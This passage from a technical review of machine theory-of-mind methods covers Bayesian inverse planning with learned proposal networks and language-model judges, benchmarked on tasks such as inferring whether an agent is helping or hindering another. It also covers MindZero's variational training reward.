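Open-ended SIPS keeps its earlier goals alongside the new ones, whereas here a good hypothesis is lost at the next step unless the network proposes it again. The program also has to rescore the early actions each time.

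### Is Bob helping or hindering?

Construction takes place on a 20 × 20 grid with ten coloured blocks in random positions. Alice wants to put two particular blocks next to each other, so she has 45 possible goals, one for each pair of blocks. Bob wants either to help or to hinder her, but he has to infer from her movements which blocks she wants. An agent that steps onto a block picks it up automatically and can put it down at any time.

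Both agents can see the whole grid and each other's actions. Alice is at level 0 and Bob is at level 1. The level-2 observer has to infer Bob's aim after every step. The two agents have 90 possible combinations of goals. Jha and colleagues point out that earlier experiments on helping and hindering had only two to four hypotheses. SIMPLE chose among about 4,000 hypotheses, but its agents already knew each other's goals.

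In Construction, a network proposes only Alice's goals. This goal network was trained on episodes in which she acts alone. There are no hidden states to propose, and the program tries both of Bob's aims. The researchers also did not need the level-by-level training scheme to simulate Bob, because they generated his behaviour with exact inference over all of Alice's goals.

At each step, the program samples a few possible goals for Alice and scores them on her movements so far. Bob has seen the same movements, so the result is an estimate of what he believes she wants. The program then works out how probable his actions would be, given that belief, if he wanted to help her and if he wanted to hinder her.

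In 100 test episodes, the method was about as accurate with six particles as exact inference was with all 90 pairs of goals. Six particles correspond to three goals for Alice, each paired with both of Bob's aims. Replacing the network with uniform random proposals made the method much less accurate.

ToMnet, trained here to output Bob's goal directly, also did poorly. Its accuracy rose more slowly over an episode than the hybrid's and levelled off at a lower level. Jha and colleagues say this is because ToMnet has no planner to check its answers and no explicit model of how Bob infers Alice's goal. ToMnet was the only purely neural method in the comparison, so a different network might still be able to do the task.

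Using more than six particles didn't improve accuracy, but it brought the probabilities closer to those of exact inference. With more of Alice's possible goals in the set, the program is more likely to find a second explanation that fits Bob's actions equally well.

The method's inferences also became less certain when Bob's behaviour was ambiguous. In one episode, Alice wanted to put the yellow and teal blocks together and Bob wanted to stop her. He first moved to intercept her, which looked like hindering. He then picked up a block, and he could have been planning either to bring it to her or to take it away, so confidence in his inferred goal fell. It stayed low while he walked towards the second block she needed, and rose again when he kept her from getting it.

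### A goal network that is usually wrong

The network that proposed Alice's goals was only about 17 per cent accurate, but random guessing among 45 goals would be right only 2.2 per cent of the time. Jha and colleagues conclude that a proposal network doesn't need to be very accurate, as long as it is better than a uniform distribution.

If each draw had a 17 per cent chance of being Alice's true goal, three draws would include it 43 per cent of the time and ten draws 84 per cent. But 17 per cent isn't necessarily that chance. Accuracy normally means how often a network's most probable goal is correct, whereas the program draws from the whole distribution. Here are three imaginary networks whose top guess is right 17 per cent of the time:

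| What the network outputs | Chance that one draw is right | Chance that three draws include the true goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.17 for one goal, and the rest spread over the other 44 | 4% | 12% |
| 0.17 for each of five goals, and the rest spread over the other 40 | 15% | 37% |
| 0.5 for one goal and 0.4 for another, one of which is always the true goal | 42% | 80% |

The first two networks are calibrated, meaning that a goal they give a probability of 0.17 is correct 17 per cent of the time. The third is overconfident in its first choice, which is usually wrong, but it is the best source of proposals because its second choice is always right when the first is wrong. Networks whose top guess is correct 17 per cent of the time can therefore make very different proposals.

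Some of the network's mistakes were probably unavoidable. When Alice takes her first few steps, many pairs of blocks may fit her path equally well, and even exact inference can't identify the right pair. The network also trained on episodes in which she was alone, while in the tests Bob was moving blocks.

The method can still work when the true goal is missing from the samples, because the observer only has to tell helping from hindering. Suppose Alice wants the yellow and teal blocks, and Bob moves one of them away, which adds two steps to her task. He could have waited instead, which would have taken him the same effort. He values each step Alice saves or loses as in the earlier boulder example, with β at 1. The table gives the probability that he is hindering if helping and hindering are equally probable at first, for an observer who has sampled only one goal for Alice and assumes Bob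 believes she has that goal.

| Goal sampled for Alice | After Bob moves the yellow block | After Bob moves the teal block |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow and teal (correct) | 88% | 88% |
| Yellow and red | 88% | 50% |
| Blue and green | 50% | 50% |

An observer who wrongly thinks Alice wants the yellow and red blocks still draws the right conclusion when Bob takes the yellow one. Of the 44 wrong goals, 16 share one block with the true goal.

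But partial overlap can't be the whole explanation. Three different goals picked at random would include at least one of Alice's two blocks 77 per cent of the time, yet uniform proposals did much worse than the network's. A random set may contain one goal that overlaps with hers and two unrelated to her movements. The network presumably proposes more goals that fit what she has done so far, and Bob would be considering those goals too. His actions depend on what he believes about Alice's goal, so the observer needs to reconstruct that belief more than the goal itself.

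Beating a uniform distribution is therefore too weak a requirement in general. A network that gives the true goal a probability of 3 per cent beats a uniform distribution over 45 goals, but takes about 33 draws on average to produce that goal. A network can also do well on average while almost never proposing certain goals. If the observer had to name Alice's two blocks, missing the true goal would always produce a wrong answer.

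### Predicting when a driver will honk

Driving is a harder test because the agents can differ in their beliefs as well as their goals. The driving test uses CARLO, a driving simulator, to model an intersection surrounded by buildings. Each driver wants to go forward, turn left or turn right. A driver can accelerate, brake, steer left, steer right or honk, and can't see cars outside their field of view or behind buildings or other cars.

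Drivers honk when they infer that somebody hasn't noticed a nearby car. To predict whether the green driver will honk, the observer has to infer what green thinks the red driver has seen. In one test episode, the program inferred that green wanted to turn left and thought red was going forward without having noticed green. It therefore predicted that green would honk, and Jha and colleagues confirm that green did.

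Each driver's planner first selects whether to move, stop or honk. If it selects moving, it then selects the action that follows the shortest path to the driver's destination. The observer's program combines this planner with the inferred goals and beliefs to predict each car's next action.

In 100 test episodes with three cars, the method predicted actions about as accurately with nine particles as exact inference did with 72. It also did significantly better than ToMnet and the version with uniform proposals. ToMnet never predicted a honk correctly, and it got much worse towards the end of an episode, when the cars were close together and the drivers had to take account of each other.

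Jha and colleagues attribute this failure to ToMnet's lack of robust nested reasoning. Another possible cause is that drivers honk only in particular circumstances, so the training data may contain too few honks for a network trained to predict actions to learn when they happen. The hybrid doesn't have to learn this from examples, because its planner already contains the rule for honking.

The researchers also tested the methods on two situations absent from training, again with 100 episodes each. One added a fourth car, and in the other, one of the three drivers ignored the other cars. The hybrid still did significantly better than ToMnet and the uniform proposals in both. The fourth car didn't require a different kind of input, since the program describes the intersection as eight lanes with room for two cars in each.

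With the inattentive driver, the hybrid's accuracy fell slightly when the number of particles reached 18, or 25 per cent of the number of hypotheses. But its predictions were closer to those of exact inference, as measured by KL divergence. Jha and colleagues explain that the program was considering more hypotheses and so became less confident in its predictions.

The two measures can move in different directions because exact inference isn't always right. Suppose an inattentive driver is about to accelerate, and exact inference gives accelerating a probability of 0.45 and braking 0.55. A small set of particles gives 0.55 and 0.45, and a larger one gives 0.48 and 0.52. The larger set reduces the divergence from exact inference from 0.020 to 0.002, but its top prediction is wrong. This could easily happen if the observer's model assumes that drivers pay attention. Open-ended SIPS was likewise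 more accurate than the exact inference it was approximating.

### How much work the networks save

Going from 90 hypotheses to six is a 15-fold reduction, and going from 72 to nine is an eightfold reduction. Jha and colleagues measure these reductions in particles rather than seconds, and the reduction in running time may be very different.

One reason is that the method starts again at every step. In a 40-step episode of Construction, exact inference can update its existing probabilities after each step, so it scores Alice's 45 possible goals on 40 actions, a total of 1,800 scores. The hybrid may draw only three goals per step, but it scores each one on all the actions so far, which comes to 3 × (1 + 2 + … + 40), or 2,460 scores. It would do more scoring than exact inference unless it stored and reused earlier results. Reuse is easy in Construction, where the same goals keep coming up and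 everyone can see the whole grid, but harder in Driving, where two particles with the same goal may contain different beliefs.

Exact inference in Construction also takes less work than scoring all 90 combinations of Alice's goal and Bob's aim from scratch. How well a goal explains Alice's movements doesn't depend on whether Bob is helping or hindering, so a program can score each of her 45 possible goals once and use the result for both of his aims.

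The time saved also has to make up for the time spent on training. Even if the program scored 84 fewer hypotheses at every step, it would need about 43,000 steps to make up for an hour of training if each score took a millisecond, or about 43 steps if each took a second.

Both problems are small enough for a program to check every hypothesis, so the researchers could compare the hybrid with exact inference, but an observer wouldn't need the networks. The networks could help much more when long lists are nested, but the draws would then have to be good enough at every level. If they were adequate 90 per cent of the time at each of three levels, independently, they would be adequate at all three only 73 per cent of the time.

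Producing the training data could also become an obstacle in a larger problem. Exact inference generated Bob's behaviour in Construction and the first set of drivers in Driving. The bottom-up scheme is meant to replace exact inference at the higher levels, but it was tested only in Driving, where it still needed exact inference about hidden cars to begin.

The agents in both experiments were also simulated, and the observer scored their actions with the same kind of planner that produced them. A person in Bob's position might take a roundabout path or forget which blocks Alice had touched. The inattentive driver is the only agent tested who departs from normal behaviour, and does so in only one way.

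### Going deeper than level 2

Jha and colleagues trained networks only up to level 2, which they consider sufficient for most everyday social reasoning. The same procedure could extend to higher levels by adding one goal network per level. They do not settle how an observer should decide the number of levels a situation needs, but suggest that a network could learn to choose it.

No later system appears to have trained proposal networks for level 3 or above. In *RIPL*, Jha, Manning and Li (2024) put an inference network inside a reinforcement learning system, so that an agent infers what others believe while learning how to act. They report that this outperforms traditional methods that learn without such a model. They aimed to train agents that reason about others, not to extend the proposals to deeper levels.

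Other work on nested reasoning has stayed at shallow levels or not used trained proposals. *MuMA-ToM* (2024) applies an I-POMDP to two agents who talk as well as act, but considers only levels 0 and 1. In *MindZero*, Zhang and colleagues reuse Construction to infer one agent's goal and don't model recursive reasoning between agents. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) mentions attempts to build recursion into language models, and calls this a remaining challenge because the models are black boxes.

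*AutoToM* can handle any level of nested reasoning, but it has no proposal network trained for each level. To move down a level, it samples a single possible state from one agent's belief and treats it as the state that agent imagines the other to be in. The number of samples therefore grows only in proportion to the depth. But if Bob thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that Alice knows where the key is, a single sample represents him as certain either that she knows or that she doesn't. This loss of uncertainty can change the program's prediction of what he will do if his choice depends on how sure he is.

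## Language models as proposers of hypotheses and judges of actions

Jha and colleagues had to train separate networks for Construction and Driving, and each goal network could propose only the goals on its list. Without new training or a list, a language model can suggest a mental state in a sentence, such as "Jessica knows the cabinet is empty and wants to waste Kevin's time".

Sentences make awkward hypotheses, though, because two of them can mean the same thing. Suppose the model generates "the key is in the red box", "Alice left the key in the red box" and "the key is in the blue box". If a program gives each sentence the same prior, the red box starts with two thirds of the probability instead of half. Open-ended SIPS merges identical particles, but merging sentences requires determining which ones are equivalent. Importance weights are also hard to compute, because the probability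 of proposing an idea is the sum of the probabilities of every way of wording it.

A planner also can't take a sentence as input, so the program has to translate the sentence into the planner's terms or score actions another way. Most systems of this kind use a language model to estimate how likely an action would be for a person in the stated frame of mind. The model's mistakes then directly affect the posterior, as with any network that replaces the planner. If the same model also proposes the hypotheses, it may fail at both tasks in the same cases. A model that handles deception badly may never propose that Jessica is lying, and may score that hypothesis inaccurately if it comes from another source.

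### Replacing only the planner

*MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) took the hypotheses as given and used a language model only to judge actions. Its test has 600 questions about 134 videos of a person looking for something in a simulated home, each accompanied by a text that describes part of the scene. In one video, Emily walks past a wine glass without picking it up and heads towards some cabinets and a microwave. The text mentions a cupcake in the microwave. The two possible answers are that she wants the cupcake or a wine glass, and the cupcake is more likely.

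Their method, BIP-ALM (Bayesian Inverse Planning Accelerated by Language Models), turns the video and text into symbolic statements, such as an apple being in the fridge. It also turns each answer into a goal, g, and a current belief, b. The person starts out thinking that the object could be anywhere, and the program updates this belief according to what they can see. Each answer's score is then

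π(a_t | g, b) × P(b | earlier belief, s_t) × (the product of π(a | g, estimated belief) over all earlier actions)

The term π is the action likelihood, which a planner would normally compute. Jin and colleagues instead fine-tuned two small language models, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and LLaMA 2 (7 billion), on 1,000 simulated videos labelled with the true states, beliefs and goals. The program uses the probability that the model assigns to the observed action as π and keeps the rest of the formula explicit.

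| Percentage correct | People | GPT-4V alone | BIP-ALM with LLaMA 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 93.0 | 44.0 | 76.7 |
| True beliefs | 95.8 | 94.0 | 88.0 |
| False beliefs | 96.7 | 13.0 | 68.0 |
| Goals, after the person opens a container and takes nothing | 83.3 | 4.0 | 72.0 |

GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, scored below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so its mistakes were systematic. When somebody opened a cabinet and closed it again, it usually chose an object inside the cabinet as the goal. Jin and colleagues suggest that it failed to recognise that the person had looked inside and changed their plan. BIP-ALM avoids most of these errors because it assigns a low likelihood to closing the cabinet under that goal, since a person who wanted the object would have taken it.

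The same generator produced the simulated people in the training and test videos, so Jin and colleagues also had three volunteers steer the character through two new apartments. They report that the method generalised to the volunteers' behaviour.

### Judging words as well as actions

BIP-ALM cannot represent one person helping or hindering another. *MuMA-ToM* adds this, with 900 questions about 225 scenes in which two simulated people share a home. In one scene, Kevin asks where a magazine is, Jessica sends him to the bedroom cabinet, and he finds no magazine there. She may have misled him on purpose or made an honest mistake, so the test-taker is told that Jessica knows what is in the cabinet and must judge whether she was helping, hindering or indifferent. In other questions, the test-taker is told her social goal and must infer what she believed.

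LIMP (Language model-based Inverse Multi-agent Planning) is the method introduced with the test. It uses Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to list the actions in the video, and OpenAI's GPT-4o to combine this list with the text and fill in gaps. For example, if the list describes somebody who "grabs some object" and the conversation is about juice, GPT-4o replaces "some object" with "juice". This step raised the accuracy of the extracted actions from 54.4 to 86.6 per cent.

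GPT-4o then turns each answer option into a hypothesis, H, with three parts:

- what the person believes about the world
- their social goal, which is to help, to hinder or to act independently
- what they believe the other person wants

LIMP scores each hypothesis by Bayes' rule:

P(H | the whole scene) ∝ P(H) × the product over t of P(a_t | history, s₀, H) × P(u_t | history, s₀, H)

Here a_t and u_t are what the person did and said at step t, s₀ is the initial state, and the history is everything both people had done and said before step t.

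A full I-POMDP would also need, at each step, the person's estimate of what the other person believes. LIMP never writes this estimate down. It puts the history in the prompt and relies on the language model to account for what each person would know. This keeps hypotheses from multiplying from one level to the next, but every prompt has to repeat the history, so the total text the model processes grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. *MuMA-ToM* lists the resources needed for longer events as a limitation. Because the output also omits the belief about a belief, an observer can't change that belief to see what difference it makes.

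LIMP shows GPT-4o the hypothesis, the history and the next action or remark, and asks it to answer A for "likely" or B for "unlikely". LIMP uses the probability of A as the likelihood because GPT-4o doesn't report the probability of a sentence it is given.

For example, Alice puts a potato in the fridge and later tells Bob, who is looking for one, that she found one there. Suppose GPT-4o gives her walk to the table a probability of 0.9 whether she is helping or hindering Bob, but gives the remark a probability of 0.9 if she is helping and 0.05 if she is hindering. If helping and hindering were equally probable beforehand, the walk doesn't change that, and the remark makes helping 18 times as probable as hindering.

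| Percentage correct | Beliefs | Social goals | Beliefs about the other's goal | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9 | 94.4 | 87.1 | 93.5 |
| LIMP (GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 93.4 | 67.7 | 68.7 | 76.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro alone | 78.9 | 43.9 | 46.9 | 56.4 |
| Llava 1.6 34B alone | 93.6 | 37.2 | 27.5 | 52.8 |
| GPT-4o alone | 67.9 | 39.6 | 44.4 | 50.6 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro was the best multimodal model in that comparison. BIP-ALM scored 33.9 per cent, about the same as guessing among the three options per question. LIMP's advantage is in the social questions, since Llava matched it on plain belief questions. Most of the models could handle belief questions when the person was trying to help, but consistently struggled when the person was trying to hinder.

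LIMP scored 55.3 per cent without the inverse planning step, so that step accounts for about 21 percentage points of its accuracy. But inverse planning can't correct the video model's mistakes. In one case, Gemini wrongly reported that Michael took the wine from the bathroom cabinet, so LIMP treated Sarah's misleading directions as help.

These results provide little evidence about how well language models propose hypotheses, because every hypothesis came from one of three answer options, and one of those was always correct. An observer in Block Words or a real kitchen isn't given a list of options.

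### Learned proposals as well

AutoToM uses a language model for proposals and likelihoods, and also to choose which mental variables to consider. Zhang and colleagues start with the smallest model that might answer the question and enlarge it only if the answer remains uncertain:

1. The language model extracts the states, actions and remarks from the story and identifies what the question asks about.
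2. It picks the hidden variables that seem necessary, looking only at the last time step.
3. It suggests a few values for each variable and estimates the conditional probabilities that connect them. The program discards very unlikely values and computes a posterior.
4. If the posterior is too uncertain, the program tries adding a goal, a belief, an observation or a model of another agent's mind, and keeps the addition that helps most.
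5. If that isn't enough, it includes the previous time step and repeats the process.

The program measures how good a model is by its utility:

U = −(entropy of the posterior) − 0.02 × (number of hidden variables)

Entropy measures uncertainty, and is 0.693 when two answers are equally probable. AutoToM stops once U reaches −0.693. In one story, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses, a monkey damages them without her noticing, and she starts arranging them in a bouquet. The first model leaves out her goal and actions, and gives a probability of 0.50 that she thinks the roses are fresh, so U is −0.733 and the search continues. Once AutoToM includes her goal of making a beautiful bouquet and her use of these roses, the probability rises to 0.97 and U to −0.195.

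This rule rewards certainty even when the answer is wrong. With two options and three hidden variables, AutoToM accepts an answer once its probability reaches about 67 per cent. If the language model misjudges the last action badly enough, AutoToM stops without considering earlier actions that might have corrected the error.

Zhang and colleagues tested AutoToM with GPT-4o on five sets of questions, including MMToM-QA and MuMA-ToM. They also removed or changed one part of AutoToM at a time.

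| Version | Average accuracy | Tokens per question | Calls to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoToM | 80.9% | 11,300 | 30 |
| Keeps unlikely values | 80.2% | 17,300 | 48 |
| Always uses every time step | 78.0% | 21,600 | 50 |
| Never adds variables | 76.9% | 11,000 | 27 |
| Treats every question as a POMDP | 72.0% | 15,000 | 36 |
| Uses only the last time step | 68.7% | 7,200 | 17 |

GPT-4o alone averaged 63.4 per cent. A version of AutoToM with variables chosen by hand averaged 82.7, so choosing them automatically lowered the average by less than two points. Looking at every step used almost twice as many tokens as the full method and was less accurate. Thirty calls per question is still a lot for a helper that has to keep up with a person, and MindZero tries to avoid making so many through training.

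AutoToM's advantage was largest on deeply nested beliefs. Hi-ToM is a set of stories with questions about beliefs nested up to four levels deep, such as where A thinks B thinks C thinks D would look for an object. On the four-level questions, AutoToM answered 55 per cent correctly and GPT-4o alone 25 per cent. These figures are rough because there were only 40 questions at each level.

The tests still supply the possible answers, but AutoToM has to propose values for the variables the question doesn't ask about, such as what Kavya wants. This is harder than LIMP's task but easier than guessing a goal from nothing. Zhang and colleagues report that AutoToM sometimes proposes hypotheses unrelated to the question, and that its likelihoods can be inaccurate when several hypotheses are similar.

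### Following thoughts through a story

*Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) came closer to open proposal with a method called thought tracing. The language model reads a story one step at a time, works out what the character perceived, and writes four hypotheses about what the character is thinking. At each later step it rewrites each hypothesis to reflect what has happened, then rates how likely the character's action was under it. If a few hypotheses have most of the weight, the program resamples. If the hypotheses have become too similar, it paraphrases them. The question about the story is not used until tracing is finished. The model then adds a summary of the weighted hypotheses to the story, and a language model answers the question from the expanded text.

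This resembles the particle filter in SIPS, with important differences. The model receives the latest action before it rewrites a hypothesis, and the program then weights the hypothesis by how well it explains that same action. Because the program doesn't divide by the probability of the proposal, it counts the action twice. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out the full importance weights, because most commercial models don't provide the probabilities needed to compute them. Their printed formula also replaces the old weight at each step, whereas a particle filter would multiply it by the new likelihood. Paraphrasing is also a weak substitute for SIPS's replacement steps, since it changes a hypothesis's wording but is meant to keep its meaning.

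Thought tracing still helped in most of the tests. With GPT-4o, it raised accuracy from 59.5 to 76.0 per cent on a set of reworded false-belief stories, where the best score from OpenAI's o1 reasoning model was 73.0 per cent. On FANToM, a test about conversations that people join and leave, it raised the share of conversations with every question answered correctly from 11.1 to 41.5 per cent.

The method's running account of a person's beliefs was much less useful for inferring goals, evidently because it doesn't compare the goals the person might have. Kim and colleagues applied the method to GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen 2.5 72B on a text-only part of MMToM-QA. For all four models, accuracy on beliefs rose by about 4 to 10 points and accuracy on goals fell by 2 to 15 points. When GPT-4o also reasoned step by step before answering, its overall score reached 69.0 per cent,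 below o1's best of 76.5.

*Overcoming Multi-Step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) improves the model that judges actions, using a "scalable Bayesian planner". The method trains a small language model to estimate likelihoods, then uses what that model learned to shift the probabilities of a much larger one. The larger model contributes general knowledge without needing the same training. The paper reports a 4.6 per cent accuracy gain over earlier methods.

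### Running the hypothesis as a program

A language model can also write its hypotheses as computer code. ROTE, a method from *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), uses the model to generate several short programs that might describe an agent's behaviour. One program might make the agent walk clockwise around the room, and another might send it to the nearest fruit. ROTE runs each program on the situations the agent has faced and compares the output with what the agent did. It then weights the programs using Bayes' rule, without using the language model to evaluate them.

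Suppose the agent has five possible actions, and the observer assumes that it follows its program 90 per cent of the time and otherwise picks one of the other four at random. An action that matches the program has a likelihood of 0.9, and any other action has a likelihood of 0.025. If the clockwise program matches nine of ten actions and the fruit program matches six, the clockwise program is about 47,000 (36³) times as probable, given equal priors. If the observer assumes that the agent follows its program only half the time, the ratio falls to 64. Like β in the Boltzmann rule, this assumption sets how strongly the actions favour one program over another, and the observer can inspect and change it.

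In grid worlds and a simulated household, ROTE predicted behaviour better than language models used directly and better than behaviour cloning, which trains a network to imitate recorded actions. The improvement was as much as 50 per cent.

Running a short program takes very little computation, so ROTE can check many hypotheses against a long history. It is best suited to routines. If somebody closes a door, a planner can work out a new route to the agent's goal, but a program that makes the agent walk clockwise has no goal to plan from unless the language model has written one into it.

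### Is behaviour easier to imagine than to explain?

*MuMA-ToM* argues that LIMP succeeds because language models are better at producing behaviour from a stated mental state than at inferring the mental state from behaviour, so inverse planning helps by replacing the harder task with several easier ones. A model can easily write a lie for Jessica when told that she wants to keep Kevin from the magazine. But if it is asked why Jessica sent Kevin to an empty cabinet, it may conclude that she was being helpful, since she answered his question.

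The fall from 76.6 to 55.3 per cent without inverse planning supports this, since GPT-4o was the language model in both cases. Having GPT-4o reason for longer didn't have the same effect, as asking it to think step by step lowered its score from 50.6 to 45.2 per cent. The size of the benefit is less certain. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same extracted text as the other methods, it scored 63.6 per cent on its own, which would reduce LIMP's lead to 13 points. In LIMP, the model also judges behaviour that has already happened and never has to produce it, and a model could be good at only one of these tasks.

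The argument also holds only if the model can predict the behaviour in question. With the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, LIMP scored 33.0 per cent overall and only 23.4 per cent on social goals, because the model couldn't predict how one agent would hinder another.

Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?*, found the same problem with AutoToM. They compared running AutoToM on two newer models of about 8 billion parameters with asking those models directly. They also tested GPT-5.4, a 2026 model OpenAI has since superseded.

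| Model | Method | MuMA-ToM | MMToM-QA | Hi-ToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Direct | 48.3% | 58.2% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | AutoToM | 37.8% | 65.0% | 39.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Direct | 47.8% | 35.0% | 44.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | AutoToM | 30.1% | 62.7% | 34.5% |
| GPT-4o | Direct | 63.6% | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | AutoToM | 81.4% | 83.0% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | Direct | 85.5% | 73.8% | 87.0% |

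The AutoToM figures for GPT-4o on MuMA-ToM and Hi-ToM are identical to those Zhang and colleagues published, so they are probably copies and don't confirm the original result. The runs on the two small models are new, and in them AutoToM made both models worse at questions about two or more people and better at questions about one person looking for an object. A small model can apparently judge whether someone who wants a salmon would open the fridge, but not whether someone who wants to hinder Kevin would send him to the wrong cabinet.

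Weak judgments can also increase token use. On Hi-ToM, AutoToM used 12,000 tokens per question with GPT-4o, 225,000 with Qwen and 323,000 with InternVL. This may be because AutoToM keeps adding variables and time steps while the answer is uncertain.

GPT-5.4 without inverse planning did better on MuMA-ToM and Hi-ToM than AutoToM with GPT-4o, so much of AutoToM's original advantage over direct questioning came from the limits of 2024's models. But on MMToM-QA, direct questioning was still the weaker method for inferring what a person wants from a search. GPT-5.4 answered 98 per cent of the belief questions correctly but only 49.7 per cent of the goal questions, no better than guessing, while AutoToM with the older GPT-4o reached 69.3 per cent on goals. Liao and colleagues don't report AutoToM's performance with GPT-5.4, a result that would show more clearly how much inverse planning adds to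 a stronger model.

Liao and colleagues ran their own method, PIP-ToM, on GPT-5.4. It keeps a separate record of what each person has seen and heard, and adjusts the language model's likelihoods to match. It scored about 95 per cent on each of the three tests, 9 to 22 percentage points above GPT-5.4 alone. So explicit structure can still help a 2026 model. But PIP-ToM relies on rules written for these kinds of question, and they say that new kinds may need new rules.

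Part of PIP-ToM's advantage comes from a weakness in AutoToM's proposals. Liao and colleagues wrote 50 stories in which a character sees an object in one place before it moves to one of two others, in or out of the character's view. AutoToM, using GPT-4o, identified the object's true location 99 per cent of the time but the character's belief only 57.5 per cent of the time, compared with 57.0 per cent for GPT-4o alone. AutoToM got all four versions of a story right in 18 per cent of cases, and PIP-ToM did so in 96 per cent. The same team designed both the test and PIP-ToM, so the comparison is not independent. Even so, a program that confuses what happened with what a person saw will misjudge that person's actions, even if it applies Bayes' rule correctly.

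### When "likely" isn't a probability

The likelihoods of all the actions a person might take should sum to one. LIMP prompts a language model to judge whether an action is likely, which doesn't guarantee this because the model can judge ten different actions likely.

Suppose Mark opens the microwave. If he wants the salmon, the microwave is the only place left to look, but if he wants an apple, it could be in any of nine containers. A planner would give the action a probability of nearly 1 for the salmon and about 1/9 for the apple, so observing it multiplies the odds of the salmon over the apple by about nine. A language model could reasonably call the action likely in both cases and rate each at 0.9, which would leave the odds unchanged. BIP-ALM's likelihoods are closer to what Bayes' rule requires, since they come from a model trained to predict the next action.

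Small biases also compound over a long scene. If a model rates routine steps at 0.9 under one hypothesis and 0.8 under another only because of their wording, 20 such steps multiply the odds in favor of the first hypothesis by about ten. Over 36 steps, the average length of a video in MMToM-QA, the factor is about 69. This may be one reason AutoToM did worse when it always used every time step, although Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to distracting information.

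Kim and colleagues found that the model's token probabilities were a poor basis for weights. Thought tracing worked better and more stably when the model instead chose from six options, ranging from "very likely (around 90%)" to "very unlikely (below 10%)".

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions can hide these faults, because it depends only on how the answers are ranked. If a program raised every likelihood to the tenth power, a posterior of 60 and 40 per cent would become 98 and 2 per cent, given equal priors, without changing the chosen answer. When Liao and colleagues made PIP-ToM's adjustments a quarter stronger or weaker, its average scores with GPT-5.4 changed by at most two points. They note that its final scores are not necessarily calibrated probabilities.

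The final version of the AutoToM paper reports that AutoToM can produce confidence estimates similar to people's. That is encouraging for a model of human judgment, but people can be overconfident too, and a helper needs probabilities that match how often it is right. In the earlier example from NOPA, fetching a plate was worthwhile only if the probability that the main agent needed it was above about 0.31.

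*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) tests a robot that acts on this kind of estimate. A person and a robot arm build a structure from coloured pieces, and each has a private picture of how it should look from their own side. The robot considers four pictures that the person might have. For each one, the language model GPT-5.4 nano predicts what the person would do, then compares its predictions with what they did. This is closer than LIMP to imagining how a person with a given mental state would behave.

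Five graduate students each played with the full system, a version that didn't infer their target picture, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning. All five completed the task with the first two, in an average of 5.2 steps with goal inference and 6.4 without it. Four gave up when playing with the reinforcement learning policy. A difference of 1.2 steps among five people is weak evidence that goal inference helped, especially as the target pictures varied between conditions.

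The average probability that the robot gave the correct picture started at 0.25 and rose at each of the two updates in a game. Ten updates are far too few to tell whether the robot's probabilities are calibrated, and Mangalindan and colleagues leave calibrated uncertainty to future work.

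## Training on the planner's scores and leaving the planner out at run time

MindZero (Zhang et al., ICML 2026) avoids AutoToM's repeated calls to a language model by scoring goals only during training. A small language model takes a person's actions so far and generates several possible goals, with a probability for each. During training, a planner or a larger language model scores how well those goals explain the actions, and higher scores earn the small model a higher reward. After training, the small model generates its answer in a single pass, without any scoring.

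Training a network on the planner's scores is the strongest challenge so far to scoring goals at run time. If the network can learn to give the answers that the planner would have scored highly, the planner is not needed after training.

### The reward

Suppose the model lists N goals, g₁ to g_N, and gives them probabilities q₁ to q_N that add up to one. Its reward is

R = (the sum of qᵢ × log(P(actions | gᵢ) × P(gᵢ))) − (the sum of qᵢ × log qᵢ)

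The expression inside the first logarithm is the action likelihood times the prior, which is the score that exact inference would give the goal. The first sum is therefore high when the model puts most of its probability on high-scoring goals. The second part, including its minus sign, is the entropy of the list, which is higher when the probabilities are more even.

By Bayes' rule, each goal's score equals P(actions) × p(gᵢ), where p is the exact posterior and P(actions) is the overall probability of the actions, averaged over all goals. Substituting this into the formula gives

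R = log P(actions) − KL(q‖p)

The model's output can't change P(actions), so the only way to raise R is to bring q closer to the posterior. Statisticians call R the evidence lower bound because it can never exceed log P(actions). Maximising such a bound is the standard method of variational inference, which turns inference into an optimisation problem.

Inference compilation trains on KL(p‖q), which requires examples labelled with the true goal. Training on KL(q‖p) only requires a way to score the goals the model proposes, so MindZero could learn from recordings of people whose goals are unknown. Its household version trained on 20 unlabelled episodes, 968 time steps in all, while NOPA's network trained on 6,000 labelled ones. Much of the difference is presumably because MindZero starts from a language model that already contains information about what people do in kitchens.

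Training uses reinforcement learning because the planner's score can't be differentiated. The model writes 32 answers for each situation, and the algorithm makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

### What the entropy term prevents

Suppose somebody has picked up a plate and could be setting the table or loading the dishwasher. The prior times the action likelihood is 0.06 for the table and 0.04 for the dishwasher, so the exact posterior is 60 per cent for the table and 40 per cent for the dishwasher.

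| Probability the model gives the table | First sum | Entropy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −3.02 | 0.69 | −2.32 |
| 0.6 | −2.98 | 0.67 | −2.30 |
| 0.9 | −2.85 | 0.33 | −2.53 |
| 1.0 | −2.81 | 0 | −2.81 |

The first sum alone is highest when the model puts all its probability on the table. This would be true even if the posterior were 51 and 49 per cent, because a weighted average of two scores can't exceed the larger one. Here, a helper that acted on that certainty would start carrying plates to the table and have to carry them back 40 per cent of the time. With the entropy included, the reward is highest when the model gives the table its correct probability of 0.6.

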